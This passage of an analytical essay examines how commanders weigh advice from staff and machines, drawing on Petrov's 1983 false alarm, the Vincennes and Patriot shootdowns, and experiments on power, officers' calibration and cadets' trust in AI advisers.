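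The calculation includes only the fact that someone objected. An official dissenter can still help by presenting evidence or an argument the leader had not considered, but only if the leader reads it and thinks about it. The review office used its right to object, but it apparently had no power to make anyone answer. A minister could put its paper aside without giving a reason, and nobody would know whether he had found a flaw in it or had not read it.

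Leigh-Mallory had no more power over Eisenhower in 1944, but Eisenhower asked him for a letter and answered it. Israel could have required anyone who rejected a paper from the review office to reply in writing within a few days, saying what evidence would change his mind and why he was not taking even easy precautions. In September 2023, this rule might have led someone to ask Aman what it knew about Hamas's plans, and the search could have turned up Jericho Wall. The rule might also have produced only a polite reply from the same officers who thought the plan was imaginary.

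Compulsory answers take time, and leaders who receive too many demands will have their staff write the replies. The office would therefore have to limit its demands to a few warnings a year, which would also make each objection more informative. An office that could order an alert itself would be harder to ignore. But if nobody blamed it for false alarms, it might order too many alerts, and the army would then learn to expect drills, as it did in 1973.

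The colonel could appoint an officer, or a language model, to argue for her software's plan before each decision. But her staff might treat the argument as a formality, and she could still reject it without giving a reason. If the general required her to write down why she rejected each important recommendation, she would at least have to read it.

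## The Soviet missile alarm of 1983 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: human judgment against machine data

In each of three incidents, people had only minutes to decide how far to trust a machine's data. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty correctly judged the report false. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for a diving fighter, although the ship's own computers had recorded it climbing steadily. In 2003 American soldiers shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted a computer that had classified the planes as missiles.

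### Petrov and the five missiles

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow where computers analysed satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react to an attack.

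Just after midnight the system, called Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. Soviet forces were already on alert. Three weeks earlier they had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, that the Soviets feared retaliation.

Petrov decided the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned mainly that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were fairly new. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. Because it could detect missiles only later in their flight, the lack of detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at first but grew stronger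 as the minutes passed.

The small number of missiles made a real attack much less likely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a new warning system gave a false alarm on one night in 100, and that the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 10,000. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack would be about 1 to 100. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds fall to 1 to 2,500. However, a small strike on Soviet command centres might have come before a larger one, which weakens this reasoning. Petrov later said that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false.

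Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm that night. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, and their sensors registered the reflections as the exhaust of rising missiles.

### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov's orders did not leave the judgment to him. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) that, under the protocols, Petrov should "absolutely" have reported the launches up the chain of command. Accounts differ about what he did. WGBH says he checked for a computer malfunction instead of sending the warning on. In other accounts, he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. If he didn't call, he had unchecked authority over the warning for some minutes, because his superiors had no chance to question his judgment.

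Petrov had no authority over the missiles. A decision to launch would have gone through the military leadership to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. The common view that Petrov prevented a mistaken retaliation, repeated in the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, assumes that everyone above him would have believed the satellite warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to launch could never have rested on a single warning system, and that ground radar and other sources would have had to confirm the attack.

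Russia had an obvious interest in making the Soviet arsenal sound safe, and a written procedure does not show what frightened leaders would have done with perhaps ten minutes left. But the radar existed and would have kept showing no missiles. Petrov was probably the first of several people who could have stopped a launch, and he spared the others from deciding under much greater pressure.

### The seven minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

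On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both civilian and military aircraft used the airport. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The ship's commander, Captain Will Rogers, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died.

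Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with Aegis tapes of the radar data and most of the operators' button presses. Times below are in GMT, and distances are in nautical miles from the *Vincennes*.

| Time | Aegis data | Events |
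|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner as it takes off |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The *Vincennes* begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a code that Iranian F-14s use; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer suggests that it may be a commercial flight |
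| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, gives the last warning; soon afterwards an operator begins reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hits |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He could not wait much longer, since the aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute and his missiles became less reliable inside ten miles.

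### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Soon after the shooting, the *Vincennes* sent its superiors a description of the aircraft that differed from its own tapes on every important point.

| | Aegis recorded | The crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 12,950 feet at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

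A transponder answers a radar query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, which the airliner did not have. According to Fogarty, the operator who checked the code had pointed his equipment at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, and another operator labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

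The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. They apparently saw this number after the shooting and misremembered seeing it before. That mistake cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired. Fogarty suggested that the operator giving those reports might have mixed up range and altitude, or read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude.

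The operator may also have looked at the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed early in the flight, and the system briefly gave the old number to another aircraft more than 100 miles away. One crew member called up that aircraft for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, close to the crew's figure of 445. Fogarty ruled out a fault in the data link between the ships, but a person could still have typed the old number. The similar speeds may be a coincidence.

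The crew had the correct altitude for most of the flight. They gave it in their radio warnings as 7,000 feet and then 10,000 feet, which matched the tapes, and their reports to Rogers were accurate until the airliner was about 15 miles away. He heard reports of a descent only in the last 20 or 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

The error lasted much longer in public. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

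### Whether Aegis identified the airliner as civilian

Some later papers describe the case as people rejecting a machine's correct answer. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but that the crew rejected this output. They cite it as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

Fogarty's report does not support this. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this still required human judgment. The radar operators could not tell how big the aircraft was. Every identification in the system came from people or their rules. Standing orders required every aircraft that took off from Iran to be labelled "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew then changed this one's label to F-14.

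Aegis had accurate data that fitted a civilian flight. The airliner was climbing at an ordinary speed inside its assigned corridor and sending a code that civilian aircraft use. Fogarty concluded only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, and Crowe doubted even that. He argued that the altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack from nine miles away. Crowe had publicly repeated the crew's mistaken version, which gave him some motive to conclude that the mistakes had mattered little. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

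The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted one instrument's brief and misleading reading over the steady data on their other displays, and then trusted one another's reports over both. Aegis made no recommendation for them to override, so it is misleading to call this algorithm aversion and prescribe more trust in the machine. A better remedy would have been to show the altitude where the captain could see it. The large screen could not display it, and Fogarty recommended changing that.

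### How expecting an attack shaped the reading of the data

The crew of the *Vincennes* had good reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April 1988, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week before the shooting. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. That morning an Iranian patrol aircraft was in a good position to guide an attacker. The airliner also took off 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the timetable in the control room.

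Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony and the tapes differed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Once the operator who reported the descent had decided that the aircraft was an F-14 ignoring repeated warnings, he expected it to dive towards the ship. The explanation is plausible, but the doctors arrived after the hearing had closed, and no test could confirm it.

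The crew's idea of an attack was also so broad that almost no evidence could count against it. A civilian code might be a disguise, and so might a flight along a civilian air corridor. The lack of radar signals was consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off. Crowe used several of these arguments to defend Rogers. Each is reasonable by itself, but together they meant that an airliner could do very little to show it was harmless. Petrov also expected an attack, but of a particular kind, so he could notice when the data did not match it.

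Flight 655's silence was especially weak evidence that it was hostile. The *Vincennes* sent its warnings on a military frequency and on the international distress frequency. In its briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf, the navy said of the military frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. If airliners and fighters are about equally likely to stay silent, silence does not help to tell them apart.

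### Who could have challenged the captain

One officer challenged the identification at about 06:51, when he jumped up and told Rogers and his air-defence adviser that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR" (commercial air). Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody followed up the warning. According to Crowe, no one else in the control room disputed that the aircraft was an F-14.

Conditions in the room made a longer discussion difficult. So many people had joined the main internal voice circuit that messages had trouble getting through, and the crew had to switch to another circuit during the fight. The guns were firing, and at 06:50 the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, which threw books and equipment off the desks. The operator who believed the aircraft was an F-14 used every gap on the circuit to report it, because he worried that the gunboats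 were distracting the senior officers, and by the end he was shouting. In that kind of noise, an uncertain objection is easier to miss than a confident warning repeated every few seconds.

Rogers had also unintentionally weakened a check by moving his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and leaving a less experienced officer in charge of the air-defence team. Crist thought this removed a second check on the team's reports. The adviser, Lieutenant Commander Lustig, could have glanced at his own console and seen that the aircraft was climbing. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted him for not verifying what he passed on. Crist censured one officer, but the defence secretary had him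 withdraw the censure, according to another release of the inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

People outside the *Vincennes* had better information or more authority. Crew members on the *Sides* saw the aircraft climbing and thought it was a civilian flight. Two of them remembered telling the officer in charge of their control room, but he did not remember hearing it. Their captain decided the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. The *Sides* was under Rogers's tactical control by then, and there is no record that anyone aboard told him what they thought.

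Rogers was seen as aggressive but was also trusted, and both reputations may have made people less likely to challenge his decisions. The encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that some analysts blamed him for being too aggressive. David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, publicly criticised him for this in 1989, and other crews had nicknamed his ship "Robocruiser". This reputation may have discouraged other officers from questioning him, although Fogarty did not find that anyone had kept quiet for that reason. There is firmer evidence that trust in Rogers mattered. The regional commander, who was in Bahrain and had no usable live data, agreed to the engagement partly because he had confidence in Rogers and in Aegis, so the system's reputation for accuracy helped make a human mistake more believable.

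### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer, unlike Aegis, classified what its radar detected, and the crews accepted its classifications.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado bomber descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the programmed description of such missiles was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent matched that description. Its transponder had probably lost power without the crew knowing, so it did not respond when the battery queried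 it. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry found that instructors had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had no easy way to check with anyone else because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules.

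On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say how. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took no disciplinary action.

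The crews had reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the computer recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be wrong. A crew could therefore see the system perform almost perfectly in exercises with many missiles and still be unable to trust an individual alarm when most of the aircraft around them were friendly.

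The army's training had made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing that said Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, returned to the problem in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The soldiers could technically overrule the system, but their training gave them little basis for doing so.

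CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts how the army set up Patriot with how the navy set up Aegis. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which would move Patriot closer to the navy's approach. Operator control would not be enough without good training and equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the navy's investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

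### Reasons for doubt, time and the cost of a mistake

Petrov's decision was a selective override. He could say what was wrong with the alarm, and he had radar that did not depend on the satellites. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have reached the same answer that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Petrov's success therefore does not justify the colonel's blanket override. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no specific reason to doubt the computer and no good second source, so telling them to be more sceptical would have helped only if someone had also told them what to look for.

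Waiting also helped more in some of these cases than in others. Each minute without a radar detection made it more likely that Petrov was right, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Rogers did wait while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 12, but the new information that reached him was false. The colonel often has hours before she must commit her reserve, enough time to ask why the software recommends another plan and to check the data behind it, which Rogers could not do.

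The cost of each mistake determines how sure a commander needs to be. If a wrong shot would kill *W* people and failing to shoot at a real attacker would kill *M*, then firing saves lives on average only when

chance that the aircraft is hostile > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

For Flight 655, *W* was 290. If an attack would have killed 37 people, as on the *Stark*, Rogers needed to be about 89 percent sure. If it would have killed all of the roughly 400 people on his ship, he needed to be only 42 percent sure. He could not have made this calculation, because he did not know how many people were on the aircraft and his orders put the defence of his ship first. But it shows that the fear of losing the whole ship could justify firing on much weaker evidence than the fear of an attack like the one on the *Stark*.

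For Petrov, the consequences of the two possible errors were far more unequal. Passing on a false alarm might have helped to start a nuclear war. Dismissing a real attack would have delayed the warning to Soviet leaders by some minutes, until ground radar detected the missiles. Those minutes mattered to a government that relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack. But once the missiles were in the air, deterrence had already failed, and firing back sooner would have saved few of the people they were about to hit.

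## Experiments on how officers weigh advice from people and machines

Experiments avoid the bias towards famous disasters because the researchers know the right answer, choose the advice and record every decision. But few generals take part, so much of the evidence on power and advice comes from students, and the most direct evidence on officers and AI comes from cadets.

### Power and the weight people give to advice

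In a typical experiment on advice, a person estimates a number, sees somebody else's estimate and may then revise. Researchers measure the revision as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a colonel thinks that 40 enemy vehicles have crossed the river, her software estimates 60, and she settles on 44. She has raised her estimate by 4 out of a possible 20, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully.

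*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) used this measure to test whether power makes people take less advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. One group then wrote about a time when they had power over other people, another about a time when they lacked it, and a third about their recent meals. Afterward, everyone saw estimates that supposedly came from another participant but were correct to the nearest dollar.

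People who had written about having power gave this advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. The first group's original estimates were no more accurate than anyone else's, but the group was more confident in them, and this greater confidence explained part of the difference in weight.

A short calculation shows how much a low weight costs. If two people are equally good at a task and their errors are independent, someone who gives the other's estimate a weight of *w* can expect a squared error of

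(1 − *w*)² + *w*²

times the original. Simple averaging, with a weight of 0.5, halves the error. A weight of 0.26 reduces it by about 39 percent, and a weight of 0.19 by about 31 percent. On these figures, feeling powerful did some harm, but the ordinary habit of discounting advice did slightly more.

In another experiment, which tested accuracy directly, See and colleagues had 126 students estimate tuition fees at seven universities and gave them earlier students' real estimates as advice, some good and some bad. The students who felt powerful gave this advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.25 for those who felt powerless. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, against $8,748. See and colleagues present this as evidence that power makes people less accurate, but a gap that large would occur about 9 percent of the time if power had no effect. The difference in weights is also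 too small to explain the gap. Under the assumptions above, it would make the powerful students' errors about 5 percent larger, but they were 14 percent larger.

Because writing about power for a few minutes is not much like holding it, See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of whom were still working full time. The participants rated their own power over pay, hiring and other decisions, and about four colleagues of each participant rated how readily that person took advice. People with more power took less advice, but the relationship was weak. On average, people one standard deviation higher in power were only 0.12 standard deviations lower in advice-taking. Colleagues also tended to describe the people who took advice as good leaders, though they may just have spoken well of people they liked.

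### Whether powerful people listen to experts

A commander can reasonably ignore a poor adviser, so it matters whether powerful people also ignore good ones. Most people notice the difference. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Of the features examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it.

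Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* that people who felt powerful were an exception. The researchers used a similar writing exercise and varied what they told participants about the adviser. The table gives the share of judgments in which participants ignored the advice completely. The coin-jar experiment had 132 participants, and the experiment on guessing people's weight from photographs had 199.

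| Task and adviser | Felt powerful | Felt powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Coin jars, adviser without practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Coin jars, adviser with ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Body weight, average adviser | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Body weight, adviser in the top 5 percent | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Tost and colleagues think that powerful people treat an expert as a rival. In a further experiment, they gave 202 adults the exercise on having power, then told some that they would later compete with their adviser and others that they would cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored the best advisers 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for those who expected to cooperate. A commander who sees a clever staff officer as a threat to her standing might therefore listen better if they shared responsibility for the result.

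This paper calls for caution. Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who had written other papers with Francesca Gino, reports that Harvard put her on leave in June 2023 and, because of concerns about data tampering, requested the retraction of four articles she had co-authored. Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued Harvard. The project has asked her co-authors where the data in all their joint papers came from, but it publishes their answers without vetting them. This is not evidence against the 2012 experiments, but it makes an independent replication more valuable.

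Estimates of how much feeling powerful reduces the weight people give advice differ widely. In Tost and colleagues' coin-jar experiment, people who felt powerless gave advice a weight of 0.63 and those who felt powerful gave it 0.14, a gap of 0.49. See and colleagues also used coin jars and a similar writing exercise, and found a gap of 0.09. The participants differed, and Tost and colleagues paid theirs for accurate answers, so the results need not match. The effect ran in the same direction in both experiments, and the smaller estimate is safer to use.

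Power may also reduce how much advice a leader hears. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, the same three researchers, Tost, Gino and Larrick, argue that leaders who feel powerful dominate the conversation, which makes their teams communicate less and perform worse. They found this only when the leader held a formal position, because the effect depends on other people deferring to the leader. This effect would add to the authority gradient aboard a ship like the *Victoria*.

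### How sure officers are and how often they are right

In See and colleagues' experiments, power reduced advice-taking partly by making people more confident. A confident officer can still be right to reject advice if she is well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matches her accuracy. About 90 percent of the judgments she is 90 percent sure of will be correct.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest public study of calibration among security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials taking courses at four military education institutions in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving military officers, who normally complete such courses around the rank of colonel. The officials made 63,130 judgments about the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest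 of the world combined.

Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time.

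Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.250. For statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance, the score works out at

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354.

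If they had said 57 percent instead, they would have scored about 0.245. The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but they lost the benefit by being too sure. Their average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than if they had answered 50 percent throughout. An officer who overrides her software only when she feels 90 percent sure may therefore be wrong far more often than one time in ten.

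Officials also tended to lean toward whichever statement the survey gave them. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The answers to such a pair of questions should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 pairs they averaged 110 percent. The wording of a question can therefore influence an intelligence assessment. In October 1973, an Israeli officer who asked whether the Egyptian build-up was an exercise might have got a more reassuring answer than one who asked whether it was preparation for war.

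The officials gave quick answers to a survey, and some of their overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, since surprising facts make anyone look overconfident. But 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident, so security experience apparently gave the officials little advantage in judging how much they knew.

Real assessments can turn out differently. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit, which found that the analysts were underconfident. These analysts had time to think and colleagues to check their work, so Friedman's results are most relevant to a commander who decides quickly and alone, as the colonel often does. A staff that writes down its reasons may be better calibrated than any of its members.

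### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before taking the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others went straight to the questions. Those who read it scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities.

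This is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Friedman could survey each official only once, so he could not test whether the improvement lasted until the next day or until a crisis. The training was mainly advice to be less sure, and it did not give officials new knowledge or help them tell good reasons for confidence from bad ones. Such advice helps a group that is too sure on average but could make a well-calibrated officer too hesitant.

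### Cadets, civilians and an AI adviser

Friedman measured how well officers judge their own knowledge, but he gave them no advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave advice to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, repeating a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024), which reported the earlier experiment, found that automation bias varied with people's experience of AI in a Dunning-Kruger pattern, named after psychologists who found that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how much they know. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some officers trust it too much.

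Participants in both experiments learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

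Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages seem to be based on all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

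Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behaviour is sensible, since test results are a better guide to an adviser's accuracy than whether it is human.

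The paper suggests that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation, since the cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, and could not have known that the researchers had made it wrong about half the time. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots, and came from nine countries instead of one academy.

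### What the figure for algorithm aversion counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. The numbers of trials suggest that these percentages do not mean people refused correct advice almost half the time, although they are easy to read that way.

The paper's percentages seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, about half of which would have had correct advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and about 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519 easier trials with AI advice. This is close to 516, the total from which the paper calculates its percentages.

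| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Expected easier trials with AI advice | 519 | 1,580 |
| Trials in the paper's percentages | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of half the trials | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of half the trials | 89% | 90% |

The 8 and 18 percent figures almost match the adjusted rates for wrong advice, which supports this reading. But the same reading would also mean that cadets rejected 89 percent of the correct advice they received, which is hard to believe given how willing they were to distinguish between good and bad advisers.

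A more likely explanation is how the researchers defined following advice. They counted participants as following it only if they switched to the AI's answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no answer to switch when the AI agreed, and the researchers seem to have counted that cadet as rejecting correct advice.

The paper says the researchers selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which would have avoided this problem. But there were two possible answers, and the advice was randomly right about half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers however skilled the participants were. That selection would have left about 258 cadet trials, not 516.

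If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice. Only about 30 of the 229 cases would then be real refusals, out of roughly 60 chances to refuse. This estimate is very rough, because the cadets had less time than during practice and a small change in their accuracy would change it greatly.

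The 44.4 percent is therefore not a refusal rate. These counts do not support either of Kahn and colleagues' conclusions, that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding about automation bias still holds, because participants who switched from a right answer to a wrong one had clearly followed bad advice.

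The evidence about officers who trust a machine too much is therefore much better than the evidence about officers who ignore one, as the colonel does. A better measure of algorithm aversion would count only the trials in which a participant was wrong, the AI was right, and the participant had seen both answers. It would also compare the AI with a human adviser of the same accuracy, because a person who ignores both equally is stubborn but not particularly averse to algorithms.

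### From cadets to commanders

Serving officers' attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to what they would do with its advice. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which participants judged descriptions that differed in several features at once, so that researchers could work out which features mattered to them. Kahn and colleagues summarise this experiment and Lushenko's earlier work with Robert Sparrow on cadets as showing that military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. An officer who says she would trust a closely supervised system may still ignore it when it contradicts her.

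The West Point cadets averaged about 23 years old and had not yet commanded a unit as officers. They received a little course credit for taking part, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft endangered no one. A senior commander has decades of experience, which may make her first judgment better than a cadet's. Experience could also give her more confidence than her accuracy justifies, as it seems to have done with many of Friedman's officials. If See and colleagues are right, her rank would add to that confidence. The cadets' willingness to listen to a well-tested adviser might therefore fade as they are promoted, but nobody has followed them long enough to find out.

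The task was also much simpler than most command decisions. The researchers knew the right answer for each aircraft, while a commander choosing between a road junction and an artillery strike may never learn which would have worked better. She cannot average her plan with the software's, as she could an estimate of the enemy's numbers. She also receives advice from the same system for months and learns something about its errors, whereas the cadets saw only ten aircraft and had no chance to learn how reliable their adviser was.

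The cadets answered the survey alone, so they faced no authority gradient, unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice moved on to the next round. In war, a commander who trusts a screen that shows no warning could make a worse mistake than one who follows bad advice.

Military colleges could fill some of these gaps with short exercises. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per group to survey officials, process their answers and give each of them feedback. A similar exercise could ask colonels for a first answer, show them advice from a system with a known error rate, and ask them to decide again. Researchers could also put some colonels in command of a small team and make others advisers, to test whether authority itself changes how much officers listen. Repeating the exercise after a night without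 sleep would make the conditions slightly more like those of war.

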